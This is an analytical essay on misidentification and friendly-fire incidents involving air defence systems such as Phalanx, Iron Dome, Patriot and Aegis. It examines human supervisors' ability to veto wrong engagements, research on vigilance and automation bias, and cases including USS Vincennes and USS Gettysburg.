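Haimovich described a constant tension between sensitivity and false alarms. An invented example shows why a force might accept many false alarms. Suppose a rocket that gets through does $1 million of harm on average and an interceptor costs $50,000. Launching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real rocket exceeds 5%, even though 19 out of 20 launches made at a 5% chance would be at nothing.

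Launching requires a higher chance of a real rocket when friendly aircraft are nearby. If one false alarm in 100 is a friendly jet, and shooting one down does $50 million of harm, firing at a false alarm has an expected cost of $500,000 plus the cost of the interceptor. Launching is then worthwhile only if the chance of a real rocket exceeds about 37%. With friendly aircraft flying, it could be reckless to use a lower setting that would otherwise only waste interceptors.

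### Drones, a fighter and a patrol boat

The Israeli military confirmed that Iron Dome hit one of its own Skylark drones during the May 2021 war with Hamas, according to The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* (2021). The crew had mistaken the drone for a hostile aircraft, according to a Haaretz report cited in Defense Mirror's *Israel's Iron Dome Shoots Own Drone*. If so, people made the identification error or contributed to it.

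An Iron Dome interceptor also nearly hit an Israeli F-15 that month. Israel Hayom's *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict* (2021) reported that the crew on the ground noticed the mistake and ordered the missile to destroy itself seconds before impact. The airmen knew nothing about it until they landed and found shrapnel damage. It is unclear whether the battery launched at the jet or the missile turned towards it after launch, but either way the missile was in flight long enough for the crew to intervene.

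Misidentifications became more common after Hezbollah began sending drones into northern Israel in October 2023. About eight months into the fighting, Iron Dome destroyed another Skylark near the border. Senior officers told Calcalist, in *Iron Dome's new nemesis*, that the air defences had already brought down several drones from the same unit and had killed migrating cranes. Flocks of birds can resemble drones in height, speed and radar return. "And when there is doubt, we launch Iron Dome interceptors," one officer said. Such a policy of accepting false alarms could apply in either semi-automatic or automatic mode.

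An interceptor can also hit the wrong target after a correct decision to launch. On 25 August 2024, during a large Hezbollah attack, shrapnel from an Iron Dome missile killed a sailor on an Israeli patrol boat and injured two others. *Israeli Navy sailor killed, two hurt by interceptor missile amid Hezbollah attack* (Fabian, 2024) reports that the military suspected the missile had been following a drone and then locked on to the boat. The military considered this more likely than fragments from a successful interception falling on the crew. Israel National News reported that the inquiry also concluded that the missile had probably switched targets. If so, approving the launch more carefully would not have saved the sailor, because the drone was a legitimate target.

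American forces made a similar mistake in February 2026, when they used a laser to shoot down a US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, according to members of Congress cited by The Texas Tribune. It is not clear who or what identified the drone as a threat.

### The incidents compared

| Date | Weapon | Mode | What it fired at | Cause | Harm | Could anyone have stopped it? |
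|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1989 | Phalanx, USS El Paso | Unknown | Unknown, during gunnery practice | Unknown | One killed, one injured | Unknown |
| Feb 1991 | Phalanx, USS Jarrett | Automatic | Chaff from USS Missouri | Unexplained response to a decoy | Minor damage; one slight injury, disputed | Probably not once firing began |
| June 1996 | Phalanx, Yugiri | An operator ordered fire | Jet towing the target | Order came too early | Jet destroyed, two airmen slightly hurt | Yes, by waiting, if the cable was long |
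| Oct 2007 | 35 mm gun, Lohatla | Manual | Ground targets, before it swung round | Broken turning mechanism | Nine killed, 15 injured | Not once it swung |
| Nov 2015 | Iron Dome | Unknown | Gunfire | High sensitivity | One interceptor wasted | Unknown |
| March 2018 | Iron Dome | Probably semi-automatic | Gunfire | High sensitivity and a commander's decision | 10 to 20 interceptors wasted | Yes, within five seconds |
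| May 2021 | Iron Dome | Unknown | Israeli drone | Misidentification, reportedly by the crew | Drone destroyed | Unknown |
| May 2021 | Iron Dome | Unknown | Israeli F-15 | Unknown | Shrapnel damage | Yes, the crew destroyed the interceptor |
| Aug 2024 | Iron Dome | Unknown | Hezbollah drone, then probably a patrol boat | Interceptor probably switched targets | One killed, two injured | Unknown |
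| Feb 2026 | Laser, Texas | Unknown | US border agency drone | Unknown | Drone destroyed | Unknown |

Nine of the 11 deaths in the table came from a gun in manual mode, and none came from a weapon known to have been in automatic mode. But the mode is unknown in six of the ten incidents, so the table cannot show that automatic mode is safer.

The causes also call for different precautions. An IFF check might have saved the A-6, but it would not have helped in the incidents caused by chaff, gunfire or a broken gearbox. Lower sensitivity would have prevented the launches at gunfire, but more real rockets would have been missed. Physical or electronic limits on where a gun can point could have protected Missouri and perhaps the soldiers at Lohatla. These limits work even if the system has misidentified its target, but they leave a gap through which a real missile could approach.

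### What the record leaves out

Official histories omit some of these accidents. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, an unfinished history of the ship, gives the speed and height of the Iraqi missile fired at Missouri but does not mention that Jarrett later hit the battleship. The same office's list of fatal accidents, *U.S. Navy Surface Ship Accidents Since World War II*, includes several that killed one sailor and a steam accident aboard Iwo Jima in 1990, but not Kirtley's death. The omissions may be oversights, but a count of accidents based on these histories would be too low.

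Militaries also release information late or not at all. Israel has not published how often its defences fired at its own aircraft in the north. The F-15 incident became public two months after it happened. After an interceptor killed an Israeli civilian in August 2024, the military took nearly six months to confirm which system had fired it, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF confirms interceptor that killed man in August*.

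Near misses are the hardest incidents to count. The F-15's crew learned of theirs only because shrapnel had marked the aircraft. If the missile had destroyed itself a little earlier, they might never have known, and the only evidence would have been in the battery's records. There may be even less evidence when a gun in automatic mode tracks a friendly helicopter but does not fire.

Vehicle active protection systems often fire with soldiers on foot nearby, so their pellets or fragments could hurt someone even when the system correctly stops a rocket. The number of such injuries is another unknown, and it is safest not to assume it is zero.

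Confirmed automatic accidents are scarce, perhaps also because crews rarely use automatic mode near friendly forces. If many crews are as cautious with Phalanx as USS Stark's captain said his was, the gun has had few chances to fire at friendly aircraft, so its small number of accidents is weak evidence that automatic mode is safe around them.

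## Whether a human supervisor can stop a wrong engagement

The argument's third premise is that supervisors often fail to stop an automatic weapon in time when it starts to engage the wrong target. Militaries can reply that a person is watching and can press a stop button. Whether that person succeeds depends heavily on how much time they have, but also on their training and on having information to check the system against.

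### What a veto requires

To stop a wrong engagement, a supervisor has to complete five steps before it is too late:

1. Notice that the system has begun an engagement.
2. Doubt that the target is hostile, even though the screen shows it as a threat.
3. Find other evidence, such as the object's speed, a flight plan or a report from another unit.
4. Decide to stop, accepting the risk that the threat is real.
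5. Act, by using the right control.

If the supervisor fails at any one step, the shot can go ahead. A supervisor who managed each step nine times in ten would complete all five only 59% of the time. The Patriot crews of 2003 noticed the tracks. But the crew that fired at the Tornado had nobody to correct the system's label, and interceptors were flying towards the F/A-18 before anyone had checked its speed.

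In semi-automatic mode, the weapon does not fire if the operator is inattentive or runs out of time. But if he never doubts the label on the screen, he will approve the shot, and the result is the same as in automatic mode.

In an invented example, a supervisor catches 90% of errors when he has 60 seconds but only 10% when he has 5. If 80 of 100 wrong engagements allow 60 seconds and the other 20 allow 5, he stops 74 of them. Of the 26 that go ahead, 18 come from the 20 with the short deadline, so his average success rate is a poor guide to the most dangerous cases.

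Misclassifying an object can leave a crew less time to catch the mistake, because their deadline depends on how the system has classified the object. They may have minutes to check an approaching jet, but if the software labels it a ballistic missile, they may believe they have only seconds.

The supervisor is therefore likely to be least effective when the threat seems fast. Yet Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) think more automated decisions may be necessary then (*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*).

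### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely happens. Research on it grew out of the Second World War, when radar operators looking for submarines became less likely to detect them as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why. According to the National Academies, people in his experiments with a simulated radar display also became steadily worse at detecting signals, and the decline began early. MITRE's *The Watching*, a review of the research, reports that the decline among wartime operators was greatest when signals were brief.

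*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites evidence that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people struggle to watch it for more than about half an hour. A four-hour watch is eight times as long. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking about what they write.

Crowded screens may make the problem worse. In an air traffic control experiment for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, people watching 16 targets took longer to detect a critical signal as the session continued, while people watching four or eight did not.

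Researchers disagree about how well laboratory results apply to real watches. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, report that people in real monitoring jobs often get breaks, which may help them stay alert. One critic blames the decline in alertness seen in laboratories on typical displays that bore people and give them little control. Others reply that automation turns more and more work into monitoring, however good the display. Real signals may be even rarer than laboratory ones (Grier et al., 2003), which probably makes them harder to catch.

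Automatic weapons also differ from these experiments in what the operator is likely to miss. A Patriot screen shows him that the system has classified something as a missile, so he will probably notice if he is at the console. He is more likely to have missed the previous ten minutes, when the same object was flying like an ordinary aircraft. Poor vigilance may therefore impair the second and third steps of a veto, doubting the label and finding other evidence, more than the first step, noticing the label. Hawley interprets General Vane's remark about "one minute of panic" as a description of crews scrambling to work out what was happening around them.

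### The dangerous middle ground

Hawley argues that systems like Patriot occupy a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. They mishandle unusual situations, so they need human help. But their supervisors are badly placed to provide it, because they spend most of their time watching the system handle ordinary situations correctly.

Supervisors also lose the skills they need. An operator who classifies aircraft himself every day gets practice in judging which ones look odd. When a computer takes over the routine cases, he loses that practice but must still deal with the difficult ones. He also becomes slower to detect a problem and take control. Hawley and his co-authors warn that the problem may grow with each generation of supervisors. The first may have learned to do the work by hand, but their successors may never have done it.

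More reliable automation can make supervisors worse at catching its errors. Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that the more reliable automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. An operator who has seen the system make thousands of correct classifications has little reason to check the next one. Greater reliability can still reduce the total number of accidents. If a system makes a tenth as many errors and its supervisor becomes five times as likely to miss each one, there will be half as many accidents.

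Hawley claims that an untrained crew makes a system fully automatic in practice. A crew can usefully intervene only if it can tell a doubtful classification from a sound one. Otherwise it will let every engagement proceed in automatic mode and approve every recommendation in semi-automatic mode, so the weapon will hit the same targets as it would with nobody there. Air defence systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. He says officials and developers treat it as met even if there is little more than "a warm body" at the console. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for a supervisor.

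Hawley's evidence is better for explaining why supervisors fail than for estimating how often they do. He says that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur but are very poor at predicting when or how often they will occur. Shootdowns are also a biased sample, because in each one nobody stopped the weapon. Some Patriot crews held fire in 2003, and an Iron Dome crew destroyed an interceptor in 2021 just before it reached an Israeli F-15. Other successes like these may never become public, so the known cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

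How an organisation trains and manages its crews also affects whether they can stop a wrong engagement. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. They conclude that doctrine, training and procedures can make crews trust similar technology too much. Organisations can counter this, they add, but accidents remain possible. Hawley points to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people have learned to stay wary during complex, dangerous work. He does not think Patriot units have reached that standard.

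### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Recent experiments have tested how people respond to wrong recommendations in a task that resembles air defence.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge from an aircraft's features whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested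 or still in testing.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge helps them judge better when to rely on it.

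But changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. Someone with that level of accuracy may be sensible to follow a well-tested adviser. The 20%, 25% and 16% figures therefore measure how much people relied on AI, not how often it misled them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked at the errors more directly in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026). In 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

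| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to be misled by wrong advice. They were also much better at the task, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Military education may be part of the explanation, but the study cannot show this, because the cadets had volunteered for a small amount of course credit and only 45% of those invited completed the survey. They also took it three years after the public did, when AI was more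 familiar.

The figures in the last row of the table, which suggest that both groups distrusted AI far too much, are probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues interpret them as "algorithm aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals almost exactly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If they included all of those rounds, many of the apparent rejections came from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

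*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two other experiments, which simulated such decisions. Participants identified targets as enemies or civilian allies and then received a random opinion from a robot, after which their accuracy fell by about 20%. They were less willing to reverse their answer when they had identified a civilian ally than when they had identified an enemy. This caution about killing might make a supervisor readier to accept a warning not to fire, but a weapon that has misclassified a friendly aircraft gives no such warning.

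### From a survey to a combat watch

People probably resisted automation better in these experiments than they would on a combat watch in automatic mode. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, while a Patriot operator may see an object that the system has already labelled as a missile. Participants who disagreed with the AI also had to act to accept its answer. In automatic mode the supervisor has to act to reject the machine's decision, so it stands if the supervisor hesitates.

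The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than one would expect of a weapon in service. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes, too soon for attention to decline as it does during a long watch.

Other differences could make a real supervisor more or less likely to err than the survey participants. Nobody in the surveys could die, which may have made participants careless, but they also did not have to fear an incoming missile. They had no commander urging them to fire and no colleague to question a mistake. A trained operator should also recognise aircraft better than a member of the public with five practice rounds. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice misleads some people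 even when they can check it, but their percentages do not estimate how often a Patriot or Phalanx supervisor would fail.

Research on this problem has become more urgent because militaries now use AI to help find and choose targets. American forces used one such aid, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war with Iran, and it reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days, according to Kahn and colleagues. A person still makes the decision, as in semi-automatic mode. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that systems that reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgement.

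### Training and displays

Hawley thinks crews can become better supervisors if they train on "tough cases" that force them to question the system. Instructors should also explain how reliable the automation is, what causes its errors and when they are likely. This would help with the second step of a veto, because a crew that knows a descending jet can look like an anti-radiation missile has a specific reason to doubt the label.

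Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent at a job as complex as operating Patriot. Simulators also cannot reproduce faults that nobody has discovered yet. But crews can learn to recognise signs of a fault without knowing its cause. The Patriot officers who saw 15 supposed missiles at once in 2003, for example, could tell that something was wrong.

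Better displays could help less experienced crews. A screen could show that a track only just meets the criteria for a missile, or that the system had classified it as an aircraft a few seconds earlier. The West Point experiment indirectly supports this. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, so they took reliability into account. The comparison group from the public hardly responded to the description, which suggests that a display of uncertainty may help only people who know how to use it.

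According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs get users to check the machine's output for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. But a supervisor with five seconds may not have time to read another indicator, let alone act on it.

Designers can also give operators more to do. Hawley and colleagues describe research that favours keeping people actively involved, even if the system performs slightly worse than it theoretically could without them. In one set of experiments, people performed better when they could move a task between themselves and the machine than when the division of work was fixed. An air defence crew might classify aircraft by hand during quiet periods and leave the work to the computer during a mass attack. The crew would stay in practice, but it would need to keep track of which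 tasks the computer was doing.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such choices must be made early because the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon enters service. It recommends a certification process before the government awards a contract, to show where a system is likely to fail. Patriot's history partly supports the case for early choices, since its classification errors persisted through years of attempted fixes. But the Army added the Weapon Safe control after two decades of service, so late changes are possible.

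### Aborting a missile in flight

An operator may still be able to abort an interceptor missile after launch, but cannot recall bullets fired from a gun. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres a second would take 20 seconds to reach a target 20 kilometres away. In that time a friendly pilot may turn sharply to escape, which a simple ballistic missile could not do, so the crew may get new evidence that the target is an aircraft.

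The F/A-18 shootdown shows how hard it can be to abort an engagement after launch. An Army board of inquiry found that there was enough evidence after the launch to stop the engagement, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not stopped it. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and attributed the board's reasoning to hindsight bias. The crew had only seconds before the interceptors reached the jet. The Iron Dome crew that saved the F-15 in 2021 showed that a late abort can work, but aborting requires people to doubt an engagement they have just approved or allowed.

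### Too much distrust

A supervisor who is quick to doubt the system will also stop some engagements of real missiles. Suppose a system begins 1,000 engagements, of which 10 are wrong. A supervisor who stops 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones saves nine friendly or civilian objects but lets about 50 real threats continue. If half of the engagements are wrong, the same supervisor saves 450 and lets only 25 threats continue. How suspicious a supervisor should be therefore depends on how much of the traffic is hostile, which can change within minutes.

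Hawley and colleagues cite research showing that trust recovers slowly after automation fails. The Patriot officers who held fire after the F/A-18 shootdown were probably right to do so, but a crew that still distrusted the system during a real missile attack could lose the base it was defending.

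## Misidentification when people decide to fire

If a person must order every shot, no veto is needed, but people also decide to fire at the wrong target. How much danger automatic mode adds depends partly on how often people make this mistake and why. The captains of two American cruisers, USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024, ordered missiles fired at aircraft that posed no threat. Both ships had Aegis, and both crews had information that could have prevented the shot. Fighter pilots have made similar mistakes within sight of their targets.

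### USS Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew remembered. Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing along a recognised air corridor, but the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

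| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending through about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code associated with Iranian F-14s |

The mistake about the code probably came first. Fogarty's team thought that an operator had left his IFF query pointed at the airfield after the airliner departed, so a military aircraft on the ground may have answered it. Once he had reported an F-14, others in the control room interpreted later information to fit, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The mistake about height was easier to make because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read successive numbers from a small panel and work out whether they were rising or falling.

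Some of the crew had doubts. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him. A sailor looked in an airline timetable for the flight, which had left 27 minutes late, but missed it. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that its pilots could not hear. Rogers had just under four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft no threat to his own ship.

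The attack on USS Stark 14 months earlier, which killed 37 sailors, probably made the crew of Vincennes more ready to shoot. Intelligence reports had also warned captains about F-14s at Bandar Abbas and possible Iranian attacks around the 4 July holiday. But the crew were already in a gun battle, which could have led them to expect an air attack even without the attack on Stark.

The death tolls roughly indicate how certain Rogers needed to be. Suppose a hostile aircraft would certainly have killed 37 sailors, and the only alternative was an airliner with 290 people aboard. If every death counts equally, firing saves lives on average only when the aircraft is more than 89% likely to be hostile. Rogers may have felt that sure, since his crew kept telling him it was an F-14. If so, he weighed the two fears correctly but was mistaken about the aircraft.

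Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action against Rogers, who completed his command and later received a decoration for it. Stark's captain had lost his career after his ship failed to defend itself. A captain who compared the two outcomes could reasonably conclude that holding fire was riskier for his career than firing.

### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS Gettysburg directed air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman aircraft carrier group, which entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to fight the Houthis. In the early hours of 22 December local time, Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier. It destroyed one jet, whose two airmen ejected safely, and narrowly missed another.

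The Navy released its investigation a year later, with heavy redactions. Marine Corps Times draws on its 152 pages for most of this sequence, in Greenwich Mean Time:

| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | Aircraft leave to strike Houthi targets in Yemen. |
| About 6 to 9 p.m. | Gettysburg loses Link 16, the data link that connects the ships and aircraft. |
| During the evening | The Houthis retaliate sooner than expected. Commanders reassign some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprises Gettysburg's captain. |
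| 11:25 p.m. | Gettysburg fires at an F/A-18, and its crew eject. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us." |
| 11:26 p.m. | A missile passes close behind another F/A-18. |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The officer in charge of the carrier group's watch has still not ordered a halt. |

Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* reports that the ships and aircraft had spent several hours fighting off cruise missiles and drones. Gettysburg's crew thought that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Their screens showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. They also tracked a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

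IFF and Link 16, which carries friendly aircraft's reports of their own positions, should both have identified the jets, but both had been unreliable for weeks. Sailors told investigators that the IFF display sometimes showed out-of-date replies, left out encrypted ones or failed to match them to the shared radar picture, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Other sensors were little help because the cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had equipment problems.

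The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new team had taken over the control room while the jets were on their way back, and nobody had told them that IFF was failing. In an invented example, suppose a friendly jet fails to answer a working IFF system 2% of the time, while a missile never answers. Silence then multiplies the odds that the object is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 50. If a fault loses half of all replies, friendly jets appear silent 51% of the time, and silence only doubles those odds. The crew should then look for other evidence, but if they don't know about the fault, they will treat silence as almost conclusive.

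The investigators found that people across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the shots, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what others had labelled a cruise missile. The investigators also thought that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet, although only about a minute separated the two engagements. But the watch officer let almost five minutes pass without ordering a halt, so reaction time does not fully explain the failure to intervene.

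The investigation put most of the blame on Gettysburg's captain. It found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him, although it accepted that some earlier events were beyond his control. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators also criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. A new captain replaced him in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times notes that he had completed a standard two-year tour and that the public report does not specify whether the Navy removed him for cause.

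The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, too little checking among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the faulty equipment. The full investigation supports a broader explanation. TWZ reports that Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the strikes. According to Marine Corps Times, the air wing's plan for defending against air attack was never fully approved and never reached every unit that needed it.

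A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had found the IFF software fault "across the board", not only on Gettysburg, so it could have misled several crews. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, and the officer said the work was continuing.

No public account suggests that Aegis chose the targets and fired without an order, and the investigation treats the engagement as the captain's decision throughout. But his decision was only partly independent of Aegis, because he and his crew relied on information that the system's faults had distorted. Human approval gives little protection if the computer and the person meant to check it receive the same bad data.

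### Aircraft lost in the war with Iran

At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15Es went down over Kuwait. All six airmen survived. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people assumed a ground-based system such as Patriot was responsible.

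Within a day, people familiar with the incident said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. The Wall Street Journal's sources, cited by TWZ, said that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. CENTCOM declined to comment on the Kuwaiti fighter's suspected role because an investigation was under way.

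The physical evidence fits the reports that a fighter shot the jets down. Images seem to show that one jet lost both tail fins, which suggests a small missile fired from behind. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) analyses a video that apparently shows an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, although nobody has confirmed that the video is authentic.

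If the reports are right, the pilot's mistake is hard to explain. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot towards the jets, who then saw what he expected to see, but the former pilot thought even this "bordering on implausible". An accidental launch could explain one loss but hardly three. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before, which gave the Kuwaitis reason to be nervous, but nervousness better explains a readiness to fire than misidentifying the same type of aircraft three times at close range.

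The official position has changed little. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites CENTCOM in listing the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire but does not say who fired. The evidence for the Kuwaiti pilot's role therefore comes from anonymous sources and images, not from a published finding.

Even a pilot who looks at his target can misidentify it. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by sight, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. Visual identification adds information that radar lacks, but the pilot's expectations still affect how he interprets it.

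The United States lost another jet this way on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile attacks on ships and American forces. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that two days later, in a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM blamed "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". CENTCOM also said that the pilot was in good condition and a full investigation was continuing. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. It is unclear whether a weapon hit it.

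The incident is a confirmed case of one American aircraft endangering another. It is too early to count it as an error of human judgement, because the assessment does not explain why the F-16 was targeted or what part the other aircraft's sensors and software played. On the day of the assessment, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term fits a crew that picks the wrong aircraft better than it fits an interceptor that switches targets in flight.

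### Control before the trigger

Larry Lewis, writing for CNA (2018), uses human mistakes like these to criticise the view, held by many participants in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, that a person's control over the final decision to fire is the main protection for civilians. He argues that because people often make bad decisions at the last moment, human control should extend over the whole process leading to a shot, including planning, placing forces, sharing information and testing.

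His evidence comes mostly from ground wars. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers expecting an attack mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, killing one girl and wounding four. In Uruzgan in 2010, a drone crew watched a convoy for three and a half hours before helicopters attacked it, causing 23 civilian casualties. The long observation did not prevent the mistake because the analysts' warning that children were present reached the drone crew but not the ground force that had to decide whether to attack.

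Lewis also notes that fratricide accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%, during major combat in Iraq in 2003. This figure shows that people often misidentify friendly forces, but like Patriot's 18% fratricide rate, it cannot measure how dangerous a given decision was.

He applies his argument to the Patriot battery that shot down Lieutenant White's F/A-18. An American E-3 radar aircraft had tracked White's jet and the jet accompanying it, and had reported both as friendly. The Patriot unit tracked them as unknown objects and did not connect its tracks with the E-3's. Planners had not set up corridors for returning aircraft, and the E-3 crew was not working with the other units towards a shared picture. The operators had not been checking the available information before the system labelled the jet a missile. People could have prevented the shootdown at each of these points, long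 before an officer ordered the launchers to ready.

Much the same happened on Gettysburg. The Navy could have kept the cruiser with the carrier longer, included its officers in planning the strikes, repaired the IFF system or warned the incoming watch that it was faulty. Any of these might have saved the jets without requiring better judgement from a captain under attack. The case supports Lewis's argument more strongly than the Afghan examples do, because the ships were defending themselves against missiles and an inquiry examined each failure in detail.

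Lewis cites changes in Afghanistan as evidence that earlier control works. From 2009, commanders paid more attention to the risk to civilians when planning operations and studied normal daily life in an area so that troops were less likely to mistake it for a threat. As a result, soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or the troops. The war also changed during this time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that these measures caused the whole decline, but the mechanism is plausible.

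Lewis found that in one period of the Afghan war, drone strikes caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft, even though the drones had precise weapons and detailed video. He attributes the difference to complicated chains of command and poor sharing of information. Automatic defences, too, should not be judged by their features alone. The same gun could be much safer on a ship that tracks its own helicopters than on one that doesn't.

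One objection to Lewis is that controls set in advance cannot replace a check just before firing. Planners cannot foresee every broken transponder or late flight, and a corridor for returning aircraft doesn't protect a pilot who has to leave it. Lewis accepts that no single practice is enough and recommends combining several into a "safety net", which could include a requirement for human approval.

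### Identification and firing mode

People and machines both misidentify aircraft, and a reliable IFF reply would probably have saved both the Tornado in 2003 and the F/A-18 in 2024. Poor identification therefore seems to be a cause of wrong engagements in both cases, but the firing mode may still matter.

| Case | Who or what started the firing | Evidence against the shot | Time to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
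| Vincennes, 1988 | Captain | Correct height and civilian code on the ship's own system | Just under four minutes |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Pilots | The helicopters' appearance | Enough to fly past them |
| Tornado, 2003 | Probably the Patriot crew | Flight path about to change | About one minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, once an officer readied the launchers | Friendly track from a radar aircraft | Seconds |
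| Gettysburg, 2024 | Captain | Several signs that the jets were friendly | Enough, according to investigators |
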